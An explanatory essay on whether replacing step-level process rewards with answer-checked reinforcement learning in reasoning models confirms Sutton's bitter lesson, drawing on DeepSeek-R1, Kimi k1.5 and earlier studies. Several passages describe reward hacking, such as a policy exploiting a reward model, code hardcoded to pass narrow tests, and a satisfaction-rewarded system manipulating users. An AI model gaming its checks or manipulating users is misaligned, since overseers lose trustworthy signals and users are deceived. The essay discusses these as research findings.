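# Does the switch from step labels to answer checking in AI reasoning training confirm the bitter lesson?

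## Rewarding the steps or rewarding the answer

A language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, adjusting it until its predictions fit that text well. The result is called the base model. It can write something that looks like a solution to a mathematics problem, but developers have not yet trained it to get solutions right.

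Models tend to do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps before the answer. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought. One way to improve it is reinforcement learning, in which a system makes attempts, receives a number for each one (the reward), and changes so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The model being trained is called the policy because it acts as a rule that gives a probability to every possible next token, based on the problem and the text so far. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the policy.

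Training can reward a model for the steps of a worked solution or for its final result. A step label is a person's judgment of whether one step is correct. A training run produces far more steps than people could read, so developers collect a limited number of labels and train another model, called a process reward model (PRM), to predict them. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, and when that result has a definite form, a short program called an answer checker can supply the reward.

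Lambert's textbook on training language models from feedback gives two examples of a checker in the chapter *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*. In the first, the model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20 and puts its answer in a marked box. The checker extracts the number and compares it with 77. In the second, the model writes a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, and the checker runs the code on inputs with known outputs. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails. Reinforcement learning of this kind is answer-checked training. Most papers call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term Lambert and his co-workers coined.

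### One equation, two solutions

The equation 3(x + 2) = x + 10 has the solution x = 2. The table below shows two attempts at solving it. One goes wrong at step 3, where it adds 6 to the right-hand side instead of subtracting it. The other multiplies only the x by 3 at step 1 and adds x instead of subtracting it at step 2, and these two mistakes happen to cancel.

| Step | One slip | Step label | Cancelling slips | Step label |
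|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3x + 6 = x + 10 | correct | 3x + 2 = x + 10 | incorrect |
| 2 | 2x + 6 = 10 | correct | 4x + 2 = 10 | incorrect |
| 3 | 2x = 16 | incorrect | 4x = 8 | incorrect |
| 4 | x = 8 | incorrect | x = 2 | incorrect |
| Outcome reward | 0 | | 1 | |

The labels follow a common convention in which a step counts as correct only if it and every step before it are correct. So the last step of the one-slip attempt fails, even though x = 8 follows from 2x = 16. A labeller who judged each step by itself would pass it.

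The two signals score both attempts differently. The outcome reward gives no credit for two sound steps in the one-slip attempt and full marks to an attempt that was wrong from its first line. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps caused an attempt to succeed or fail. Step labels answer much of it directly but take someone's time to produce, while an outcome reward leaves all of it to the training algorithm.

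Step scores can be gamed when a model supplies them. A PRM imitates its labellers imperfectly, so a policy under training can drift towards whatever the PRM overrates. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that answer checkers had removed gameability from outcomes and that PRMs bring it back in the steps. But answer checkers can still be gamed. The tests in Lambert's Fibonacci example cover only the inputs 0, 1 and 10, so a function that returns 0 for 0, 1 for 1 and 55 for everything else earns the full reward.

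### How one number per attempt trains a policy

A single 1 or 0 at the end of several thousand tokens can teach a model something about reasoning because training compares that reward with the expected reward. The difference between the two is called the advantage. An attempt should become more likely if it did better than expected and less likely if it did worse.

Proximal Policy Optimization, for years the usual algorithm for language models, gets the expectation from a value function: a prediction, made partway through an attempt, of the reward the attempt will finally earn. The value function is typically another model about as large as the policy, which costs memory and computation, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when the only reward arrives at the last one. For these reasons *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, dropped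 it. The replacement, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of attempts at the same question and uses the group's own average as the expectation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the policy makes 16 attempts at the equation and 4 of them end in x = 2. (DeepSeekMath sampled 64 per question.) The rewards are four ones and twelve zeros, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, about +1.73. Each wrong attempt gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, about −0.58.

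Every token in an attempt then receives that attempt's number. The update raises the probability of each token in the four correct attempts and lowers it for each token in the twelve wrong ones. A clipping rule limits how much one update can gain by changing any token's probability, and a penalty helps keep the policy close to a reference copy of itself. If the attempt with cancelling slips is in the group, every token in it gets +1.73, including those in its two errors.

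A correct attempt affects training more when fewer attempts in its group are correct. If a share p of the group is correct, each correct attempt gets √((1 − p) ÷ p). With one success among 16 attempts, the success would get about +3.87 and each of the fifteen failures −0.26. When all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group, so *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect attempt. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) still used the formula, with a reward of 1 or 0 from a checker.

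This credit is blunt but informative on average. A correct expansion of the bracket appears in nearly all the attempts that reach x = 2 and in only some of those that do not, so over thousands of groups, training raises the probability of that step more than it lowers it. Attempts whose mistakes cancel out are rewarded too, but two random mistakes in algebra seldom cancel. The method saves on labelling, but it needs many attempts to learn what a labeller could have pointed out in one.

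GRPO can also take step scores, and DeepSeekMath tried this as well. A PRM scores every step of every attempt, the algorithm normalises those scores by the mean and standard deviation of all of them together, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end. Applying both versions to a group that contains only the two attempts above, with the labels read as 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, gives these advantages:

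| Step | One slip, outcome reward | One slip, step labels | Cancelling slips, outcome reward | Cancelling slips, step labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +2.31 | +1 | −2.31 |
| 2 | −1 | +0.58 | +1 | −1.73 |
| 3 | −1 | −1.15 | +1 | −1.15 |
| 4 | −1 | −0.58 | +1 | −0.58 |

With step labels, the policy learns to expand the bracket correctly and avoid the slip at step 3, whereas with the outcome reward alone, it learns from this pair to prefer the incorrect expansion. A group of two exaggerates the danger, but the example illustrates what worried researchers about training on answers.

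### What the early comparisons found

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) tested that worry at DeepMind in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with integer answers, and measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model gets wrong. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose working contains at least one wrong step, as judged by human raters, so it includes solutions like the one with cancelling slips.

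The training methods ranged from feedback on answers only to feedback on every step. At the answer-only end, the team showed the base model five worked examples in the prompt, sampled many solutions, kept those with the right final answer, trained the model on them and repeated the process. At the other end, they trained the model to imitate the worked solutions that people had written for GSM8K. They also built two reward models. The outcome-supervised model predicts at each step whether the final answer will be correct, which makes it a kind of value function. The process reward model (PRM) was trained on 9,856 step labels, which came from annotators marking the first major mistake in 1,560 sampled solutions. Either reward model can score 96 finished solutions to help choose one, which is called reranking, or guide reinforcement learning.

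| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Trace error | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human solutions | majority vote | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on answers | majority vote | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| Imitation of human solutions | outcome reward model | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on answers | outcome reward model | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on the outcome reward model | outcome reward model | 3.4% | 12.7% |
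| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on the PRM | PRM | 3.8% | 12.9% |

The two kinds of feedback led to nearly equal accuracy on final answers, and the answer-only method needed one to four tokens of human supervision per question, while imitation needed hundreds. But reinforcement learning on answers produced more faulty reasoning: 19.8% of its solutions with correct final answers contained wrong steps, compared with 11.4% for imitation. One of its faulty solutions, to a problem about a man who changes his face mask, reaches the correct total of 12 after stating that "there are 2 days in a day".

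It is easy to read too much into that gap. The trace figures are noisy: depending on whether one rater or both had to object to a step, the 19.8% could be anything from 7.9% to 31.7%. The "process" side of the comparison is also imitation of complete human solutions, which is a different thing from step labels. The closest the study comes to isolating the labels is in the last two rows of the table, and there the reward model that had seen only answers did as well as the PRM. (Even these rows are not a clean contrast, because the team started the PRM from the outcome model's parameters.)

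Uesato and colleagues attributed the tie to their outcome reward model learning to check steps, even though it was trained to predict success. The model agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time, probably because spotting a bad step is easier for a model than computing the answer internally. The researchers warned that this might be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. In other settings bad conduct can raise the score. A system rewarded for reported user satisfaction, for example, might do well by manipulating its users. Their rule of thumb was to use outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

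About six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) did more than any other study to raise expectations for step labels. The OpenAI team moved to MATH, a much harder set of competition problems, and released about 800,000 human step labels as PRM800K, compared with fewer than 10,000 in the DeepMind study. They trained a PRM on the human labels and an outcome reward model on final answers, then used each to pick the most promising solution from a large pool. The PRM picked correct solutions clearly more often, and its picks were correct for 78% of a representative subset of the MATH test problems. The team also found that the same number of labels improved the PRM more when they chose which solutions to send to labellers, a technique known as active learning.

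Lightman and colleagues compared how well the two reward models chose among finished solutions. They did not use either one to train the policy by reinforcement learning, so the same model wrote the solutions in both cases. When a reward model only ranks a fixed pool of solutions, an occasional misjudgement means getting an occasional problem wrong. In reinforcement learning, the policy shifts towards whatever earns a high score, so it can learn to repeat an error that the reward model fails to catch. A PRM could therefore win the 2023 comparison and still be a poor source of reward. The DeepMind team had trained a policy against a PRM, but they used easy problems and a small set of labels, and the PRM showed no clear advantage over the outcome model.

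Many researchers nonetheless took the result as a sign that step-level feedback was the way to teach models to reason. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and the report on Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5, both from Chinese laboratories, described strong reasoning models trained without a PRM, mainly with rewards for correct final answers. Other developers soon adopted answer-checked training, and it became the core of most recipes for reasoning models published that year. One interpretation is that the change is a new instance of what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the bitter lesson, that general methods which exploit computation beat methods built on human knowledge. Another is that answer checking won because answers in mathematics and code are easy to check automatically, and that feedback on steps will return when models take on open-ended tasks and long work as agents.

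## What the bitter lesson claims, and how to recognise a case of it

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argued from 70 years of artificial intelligence research that general methods that exploit computation win in the end, and by a large margin. In most of his examples, researchers had expected methods built on human expertise to do better.

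His reason is that the price of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers nonetheless tend to design systems as if their computers will never improve. On a fixed computer, one of the few ways to get better results is to build in what people know about the problem. But in little more time than a typical research project takes, far more computation becomes available. Methods that can use it improve a great deal, while methods that depend on their designers' knowledge improve mainly when the designers add more of it.

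Sutton named search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem to scale in this way without limit. Search tries out many courses of action and compares where they lead. Learning adjusts a system using data or its own experience. Besides chess and Go, he pointed to a speech recognition competition that the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants built knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract into their systems, and they lost to entrants whose statistical models did much more computation.

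Sutton saw the same four-part pattern in each field. Researchers build their knowledge into a system. This helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even holds back further progress. A breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that scales up computation through search and learning. The lesson is bitter because researchers favoured the losing approach.

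Sutton wrote that human knowledge and computation need not conflict but tend to in practice, for three reasons. Time spent on one is time taken from the other, researchers become attached to the approach they have invested in, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it harder to scale. A successful system that combines the two is therefore not a counterexample by itself.

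### Four questions for an alleged case

Each part of the pattern can be turned into a question about any claimed instance of the lesson:

1. What human knowledge did researchers build in?
2. Did it improve results at first?
3. Did its benefits level off, or did it get in the way, as computation grew?
4. Did a rival method overtake it, and did the rival win by using more computation for search or learning?

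A claimed case of the bitter lesson can fail in any of four ways. If nobody built in much knowledge, one general method has replaced another. If the knowledge never helped, the old method was a poor idea from the start. Researchers may also drop a method because it is expensive or awkward to run, before anyone knows whether its benefits would level off. And a rival method can win for reasons that have little to do with computation, such as better data or a problem that suits it.

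Three famous game-playing programs show how hard it can be to get clean answers.

| Game | Knowledge built in | Early benefit | Later limit | What overtook it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Rules for choosing moves | Probably: many early programs relied on them | Yes: the rules became unmanageable | Deep Blue: deep search with a hand-tuned position score |
| Backgammon | Expert games and hand-crafted features | Yes: a computer championship in 1989 | For expert games, probably; for the features, no sign of one | TD-Gammon: learning by self-play, with the same features |
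| Go | Records of human games | Yes: AlphaGo beat the best human players | Unclear | AlphaZero: search and learning by self-play, without human games |

Deep Blue was the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Many earlier programmers had tried to tell their programs what kind of move to make in each kind of position. Sutton (2001) wrote in *Verification, The Key to AI* that there were too many kinds of position, and that every new piece of advice increased the risk of unexpected interactions with the rest. Deep Blue instead examined about 200 million positions a second, looking several moves ahead and choosing the move that led to the best position it could force.

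It still needed a score for how good each position was, because it could not search to the end of the game. People wrote and tuned that score, drawing on chess books and known weaknesses of computer play. So the standard example of the bitter lesson contains a lot of human knowledge. It still counts as a case because Sutton attributes the victory to massive search on special hardware, so whether the winner used any human knowledge can't be the test.

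Backgammon comes closer to a controlled comparison because one researcher built both programs. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, first describes Neurogammon, which learned from recorded expert games. Its input included the number of checkers at each location on the board and hand-crafted numerical features that encoded expert concepts. Neurogammon won the backgammon championship at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad but remained well below the best human players. Deep search could not close that gap because 21 different dice rolls, with about 20 legal moves each, give several hundred continuations per turn, compared with 30 to 40 in chess.

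In TD-Gammon, Tesauro replaced the expert games with self-play. A neural network estimated the likely outcome of each position, and the program chose the move that led to the best estimate. After each move, training shifted the network's earlier estimates towards its latest one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. The network therefore learned its own position score, which is a value function, from game results alone. It started with random weights, and its first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal human play.

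With only the raw board as input, the best of these networks played 200,000 games against itself and reached roughly Neurogammon's level. Self-play made up for the lack of expert games and features. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's features to the input, and the new versions went far beyond every earlier program. Version 1.0 lost by about a quarter of a point per game over 51 games against leading players. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point. Some of the progress after version 1.0 came from longer training and a shallow search, but version 1.0 was already far stronger than Neurogammon.

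TD-Gammon is therefore only partly a case of the bitter lesson. Self-play made expert games unnecessary, but expert features still made the program stronger when Tesauro wrote, so the raw network's success did not show that those features were obsolete.

Go comes closest to the full pattern. Google DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on human games, while its successor AlphaZero started from the rules and learned by playing itself. In the podcast interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel that AlphaZero was an improvement because it used no human knowledge and learned only from experience. Patel had just pointed out that AlphaZero also had a different architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing human games. It is also hard to say that the human games had stopped helping, since AlphaGo was already stronger than any person. The main evidence that they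 had become a limit is that a program trained without them did better, so the answer to the third question depends on the answer to the fourth.

### Three claims under one name

Sutton's essay makes three claims that people often conflate. The first is that researchers should build in only the methods for finding things out and leave the finding to the system, because the contents of minds are endlessly complex. Sutton wants "agents that can discover like we can", without our discoveries already built into them. The second is that the methods worth having are those that keep improving as computation grows. The third is a prediction that such methods will continue to outperform others.

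The three games support these claims to different degrees. Deep Blue is good evidence about scaling, but people supplied its criteria for judging positions, so it is poor evidence about the source of knowledge. TD-Gammon improved with larger networks and more training games, but its best versions also relied on features Tesauro designed. AlphaZero supports both claims. The forecast has weaker support than either, since it depends on computation continuing to get cheaper and on future problems resembling past ones. Sutton also chose his examples after the winners were known, and a fair test of a forecast needs cases picked in advance.

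Critics and enthusiasts often attribute a stronger claim to Sutton. In *Game over for pure LLMs*, the AI critic Gary Marcus takes the thesis of Sutton's essay to be that progress has always come from scaling and never from hand engineering, which he considers overstated. But Sutton wrote that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes a "soft" reading, that approaches based on human knowledge have historically lost to those based on computation, from a "hard" one, that scale is all you need. She doubts that many language researchers seriously hold the hard reading, and Sutton's essay does not commit him to it either.

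Someone who calls answer-checked training a case of the bitter lesson could mean any of the three claims. For example, DeepSeek-R1 might be evidence that a method scales well even if most of the model's knowledge came from the human-written text used to train its base model.

### The Verification Principle

The rules of chess, backgammon and Go determine who has won, so a program can play as many games as its computers allow without anyone having to judge the results. None of the four questions covers where that judgment comes from, although Sutton made it the central subject of his 2001 essay.

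There he argued that the knowledge an AI system can build up and keep correct is limited to what the system can check itself, a claim he called the Verification Principle. If a system cannot check whether it is working properly, people have to find and correct its errors, so it can grow no larger than they can monitor and understand. Sutton summed up the danger in the slogan "Never program anything bigger than your head". He had in mind large hand-built databases of facts, such as CYC. Someone could enter the statement that birds have wings, but the database had no way of checking it.

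A system can meet the principle at one level and fail it at another. Deep Blue's search verified that its chosen move led to a good position, but it did not check the human-tuned definition of "good". TD-Gammon also checked its definition, by comparing its estimates with what happened later in the game. People gave both systems the rules for what each move does, which was possible because a board game has few legal moves and their effects are exact. Sutton noted that most everyday decisions are different, since someone who takes a bagel to a colleague's office cannot be sure that she will be there.

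Both sides of the dispute over reasoning training can appeal to this principle. Those who see a new bitter lesson can point out that with step labels, a person is back to checking the system's work. A policy that learns a new style of solution may need new labels, whereas an answer checker can assess millions of attempts without anyone reading them. On this view, answer checking brings a system much closer to being able to check for itself whether it is right.

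People who attribute the method's success to easy checking can also explain why it should have limits. On their view, learning depends on verification, so success in mathematics and programming would be weak evidence about how well the method would work on research proposals or advice, which no program can reliably check.

The disagreement is partly about what "itself" means. People write the answer checker and often supply its reference answers. The policy has this help during training but usually not when it later answers a new question. The checker also verifies only the final answer, so it passes the algebra solution with cancelling slips. On a strict reading, answer-checked training satisfies little of the principle beyond verifying results during training.

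### Sutton on language models

In 2025 Sutton told Patel that it was an interesting question whether language models were a case of the bitter lesson. He said they use massive computation and can keep scaling until they run out of internet text, but they are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to perform better and scale further. If they do, language models will be a new example of the lesson, as the method that relied on human knowledge and was overtaken.

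Patel asked why developers could not start with a language model and add learning from experience afterwards, which is roughly what they do in answer-checked training. Sutton agreed that the plan isn't bad in principle. He said it had always turned out badly in practice, and speculated that this was because people get locked into the approach based on human knowledge. Some critics think he underestimates the value of this starting point. Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, argues that imitating people saves an extraordinary amount of computation, since the alternative is to relearn what evolution and human culture have already worked out. If Trask is right, developers who want to make the best use of computation have good reason to keep using human text.

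Patel cited models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as evidence that reinforcement learning can give a language model real goals. Sutton replied that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is "more like standard planning", whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. By his account, success in mathematics does not show that the same training will work in less formal settings.

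Later in the interview, Patel asked whether the lesson would still apply once AI systems could do the work of AI researchers. Sutton answered that it was an empirical observation about one period of 70 years and would not necessarily apply to the next 70. His answer doesn't affect the historical claim, but it considerably weakens the forecast, and it means that people who cite the lesson as a law of nature are claiming more than he does.

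He gave a more practical version of the idea in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview with Sutton and his former student, with whom he has founded a company called Oak Lab. Researchers should look for methods that scale with computation rather than with human input. Sutton added that this does not mean simple algorithms: "You need fancy algorithms", as long as they can use more computation. (Javed applied the same standard to synthetic data and simulators, which he thinks are limited by the people who design them.)

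When asked whether language models fit the essay, Sutton called them both a positive and a negative example. He said they had allowed enormous scaling, but may become a negative example because the internet is finite and a method that relies on it eventually runs short of human knowledge. He also repeated that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and blamed the conflict between them on researchers who wanted existing knowledge to win.

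Sutton returned to the concern of the 2001 essay when he asked what keeps a system's knowledge correct. He said that people give a language model a lot of further training to make sure it is correct, then freeze the result. Answer-checked training automates part of this work, but developers still choose what to train on and when to stop. The resulting model falls short of the system Sutton has in mind, which would keep correcting itself while in use.

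### Brooks's objection

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week of the original essay. In *A Better Lesson*, Brooks (2019) argued that machine learning still needed human knowledge and had only moved it somewhere less visible.

His main example was image recognition. The convolutional networks behind its success can recognise an object anywhere in a picture because people designed them to treat all positions alike. He thought a network that had to learn this from examples would need many orders of magnitude more computation. The same networks lacked other useful knowledge. A few pieces of tape on a stop sign led one of them, trained for self-driving cars, to classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People avoid this mistake because they know that stop signs are red, and they perceive the colour as red even when the lighting changes.

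Engineers could fix the problem by building in a stage that corrects for lighting, or by collecting and labelling enough images for the network to learn the correction. Brooks saw no real difference between these solutions, because the labels contain human knowledge just as the extra stage does. He called it "sleight of hand" to count that knowledge in one and ignore it in the other. He wanted researchers to compare everything each approach requires, including human ingenuity, money and energy.

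Brooks's objection is strong against any claim that learning systems do without human knowledge, but Sutton did not quite make that claim. He mentions in his essay that modern vision networks have convolution and certain invariances built in, and he presents this as very little compared with the older methods. The objection is also weaker against convolution than against labelled data, because researchers can design a convolutional layer once and use it for many tasks, in networks of any size, whereas a new task usually needs new labels.

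A reader's comment under his post suggests another way to tell helpful built-in knowledge from harmful, which is to check that it rules out incorrect solutions without ruling out correct ones. Position-independence in a vision network passes this test for most tasks. An answer checker ideally passes too, because it rejects wrong results without restricting how the model reaches a right one. A labeller who marks down an unfamiliar but valid step fails it.

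Brooks also questioned whether the cost of computation will keep falling, as Sutton's argument requires. He reported that some computer architects thought the doubling time for computation on a single chip had stretched from one year to twenty, and he worried that large training runs were already too expensive for university departments. Costs can also fall through cheaper or more specialised hardware, as well as through denser chips. In the 2026 interview, Sutton still assumed a doubling about every 18 months, or roughly a hundredfold increase in ten years. If progress became much slower, hand-built knowledge would stay useful for longer.

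Rogers extends the charge of hidden human work to language models. She points out that Sutton's essay is about the knowledge that researchers put into their systems, which leaves a loophole for knowledge in the training data. Programs can generate unlimited games of Go without human work, but people have to write the text that language models learn from. In her view, scaling has therefore made language models more dependent on human knowledge. She considers this unavoidable in subjects where human knowledge is a large part of what a system has to model, unlike physics and abstract logic.

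Mathematics is a borderline case under that distinction. The validity of a proof does not depend on human opinion, but a base model learns mathematical language and technique from human writing, and people wrote many of the training problems. Brooks's objection applies to both kinds of feedback, since answer checkers need problems and reference answers just as PRMs need step labels. The relevant comparison for the bitter lesson is how much new human work each method requires for each further improvement.

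## The argument that dropping step labels confirms the bitter lesson

The argument applies Sutton's pattern to the change in reasoning training, and it has four premises:

1. Step labels build human ideas of good reasoning into a model.
2. They improved results at first.
3. They then held progress back.
4. A simpler method that makes better use of computation overtook them.

Much of the thinking behind the switch came from the labs that made it. DeepSeek's researchers suspected that human-defined patterns of reasoning limit what a model explores, and they argued in *DeepSeek-R1* that a model trained to copy people's solutions cannot improve much on them. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, describes the hope that a strong enough base model will find effective ways of reasoning by itself if outcome rewards give it feedback on its results.

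### R1-Zero

The best evidence for the argument is R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained while developing R1. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which developers usually train a base model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning.

The prompt's only instruction was to write out the reasoning and then the answer, each inside its own tags. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy, as scored by an answer checker, and to keeping the reasoning inside the tags. Neither part depended on the content of the reasoning.

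At each of 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. The run took roughly 101,000 GPU-hours, and DeepSeek put the cost at $202,000, not counting the base model. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition whose answers are numbers, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and a majority vote over several attempts raised it to 86.7%. DeepSeek-V3, a conventional chat model built on the same base, scored 39.2%.

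The model's solutions also grew longer throughout training, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. One solution from partway through training breaks off in the middle of a derivation, includes the phrase "aha moment" and then goes back over the algebra. Training rewarded this kind of checking only through the final answer.

Two details make this a little less striking. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length, and accuracy and response length both jumped, so part of the late improvement followed a human change to the settings. The base model had also seen plenty of reasoning in its training text, including web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. To check whether R1-Zero had copied its habits from earlier reasoning models, DeepSeek gave similar training to Qwen2-Math-7B. That model came out in August 2024, a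 month before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. After the training, it reached 22.3% on the same AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. Copying from reasoning models is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the model could still have drawn on human-written mathematics.

### What the full R1 recipe added back

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English in a single chain of thought. The model was also weak at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek fixed these problems in R1 by bringing back a good deal of human guidance over four stages of training.

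The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand long solutions, which DeepSeek called cold-start data. R1-Zero generated the raw reasoning, and the team kept attempts with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more of it to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek did this mainly to make a better product. It warned that R1's vivid reasoning style reflects its engineers' choices and should not be taken as a sign of human-like intelligence.

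The second stage was reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, plus a bonus for keeping the chain of thought in one language. In a test on a smaller model, that bonus slightly lowered performance on programming problems. In the third stage, DeepSeek went back to supervised fine-tuning. It used about 600,000 reasoning solutions, sampled from the model and filtered for correctness, and 200,000 examples of other tasks. The last stage combined answer checking with learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used these reward models only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps because training with them for longer led to reward hacking.

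| Model | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | LiveCodeBench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on checked answers | 77.9 | 88.1 | 50.0 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | Imitation of the cold-start solutions | 59.0 | 58.0 | 57.5 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards | 74.0 | 73.9 | 63.5 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | Imitation of about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 64.6 | 62.1 |
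| R1 | Reinforcement learning with rules and reward models | 79.8 | 78.8 | 65.9 | 87.6 |

(CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and AlpacaEval compares responses to general requests.)

R1 Dev1 had only imitated a few thousand solutions and had not yet had any reinforcement learning of its own, so its lower AIME score (59.0, against 77.9 for R1-Zero) doesn't prove that human-styled reasoning does harm. It is better to compare R1-Zero with the finished R1, and those results are mixed. R1-Zero did better on the Chinese olympiad and on a set of graduate-level science questions, which fits DeepSeek's suspicion about human patterns. R1 did slightly better on AIME and much better at programming. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute either result to human style.

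DeepSeek's work on smaller models counts against a strong version of that suspicion. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% on AIME. A model of the same size trained only to imitate R1's 800,000 examples scored 72.6%. So training a model to copy existing reasoning can work far better than having it develop its own. A defender of the bitter lesson can fairly reply that R1 had learned much of that reasoning through reinforcement learning.

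### Kimi k1.5

Moonshot AI reached a similar result at the same time, which makes it less likely that the first success was a fluke. *Kimi k1.5* (2025) reports 77.5% on AIME 2024 and 96.2% on a 500-problem sample of MATH, about level with OpenAI's o1. Moonshot's model reached these scores without tree search, a value function or a process reward model (PRM).

Tree search here means building a branching set of partial solutions and using a second model to decide which branch to extend. The Kimi team left it out, arguing that both the partial solutions and the verdicts on them can be written as text, so a model with enough room can write one long chain in which it tries an idea, criticises it, backs up and tries another. The length of the chain then plays the same role as the computing budget in an explicit search. The team trained with chains of up to 128,000 tokens and found that performance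 kept improving as the allowed length grew.

The Kimi team dropped the value function because they thought that penalising errors would discourage the trial and error from which a model learns to recover. This is the closest either report comes to explaining how step-level feedback could hold a model back. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem. It makes an error that cuts the chance to 20%, then notices and repairs the error and gets the right answer. A perfect value function would give the error an advantage of −0.3 and the rest of the attempt +0.8. With the outcome reward alone, every token gets +0.5, including those in the error.

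This is a hypothesis, and the example can also support the opposite view. The value function penalises the mistake, but it rewards the recovery more strongly than the outcome reward does. A model trained this way might learn both to make fewer errors and to repair those it makes. Whether it would make enough errors to learn from would need to be tested.

Kimi k1.5 also relied on human ideas about reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned the model on a small set of solutions chosen to display planning, evaluation, reflection and exploration, which they regarded as fundamental to human-like reasoning. DeepSeek feared that similar guidance would limit exploration, yet Kimi k1.5's AIME score was within half a point of R1-Zero's. Because the base models differ, the scores do not show that this fine-tuning was harmless, only that a model can reach that level with it.

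### The comparison with AlphaZero

People who see a new bitter lesson here often compare R1-Zero with AlphaZero, which learned without the human games used to train AlphaGo. On this view, imitation helps reinforcement learning get started, and researchers can remove it once the learning works. R1-Zero seems to fit this pattern because it was trained without supervised examples of reasoning.

But AlphaZero started with random play, while R1-Zero started with a base model that had already learned from a huge amount of human writing. That arguably puts R1-Zero closer to AlphaGo. AlphaZero's reward was also practically impossible to cheat. And a system can learn without human examples but still get rewards for intermediate steps. DreamerV3, a program that learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without watching people play, earned a reward for each of 12 milestones leading up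 to the diamond.

The methods also differ. AlphaZero combined tree search with a value function, and DeepSeek tried to do the same for language by dividing answers into parts, using a value model to guide a tree search through them, and training both the policy and the value model on the results. Text allows vastly more continuations than a board game, so the team limited how far the search could expand at each point, which could leave it stuck on mediocre solutions. A value model accurate enough to guide the search was also hard to train. R1-Zero still learned from computation, but it succeeded only after DeepSeek had given up on the parts of AlphaZero that most resemble Sutton's idea of search.

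### How much step labels prescribe

A labeller who marks 2x = 16 as wrong rules out a mistake but leaves every valid method open. A worked solution is much more restrictive, because a model trained to imitate it also learns one person's method and way of explaining. DeepSeek gave its hypothesis about human reasoning patterns as its reason for skipping supervised fine-tuning on such solutions. It gave separate reasons for rejecting PRMs, so citing the hypothesis against step labels extends it beyond DeepSeek's use of it.

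Step labels do carry some assumptions about method. Someone has to decide where one step ends and the next begins, and labellers may reject a valid step because it is unfamiliar. A bigger problem is the common convention that a step counts as correct only if every earlier step is correct. If a model makes a mistake, writes "wait" and corrects it, the correction gets no credit. The convention suits the short solutions that models wrote in 2023, which seldom revised earlier steps. It would have discouraged R1-Zero from correcting its own mistakes, one of the most useful behaviours the model developed.

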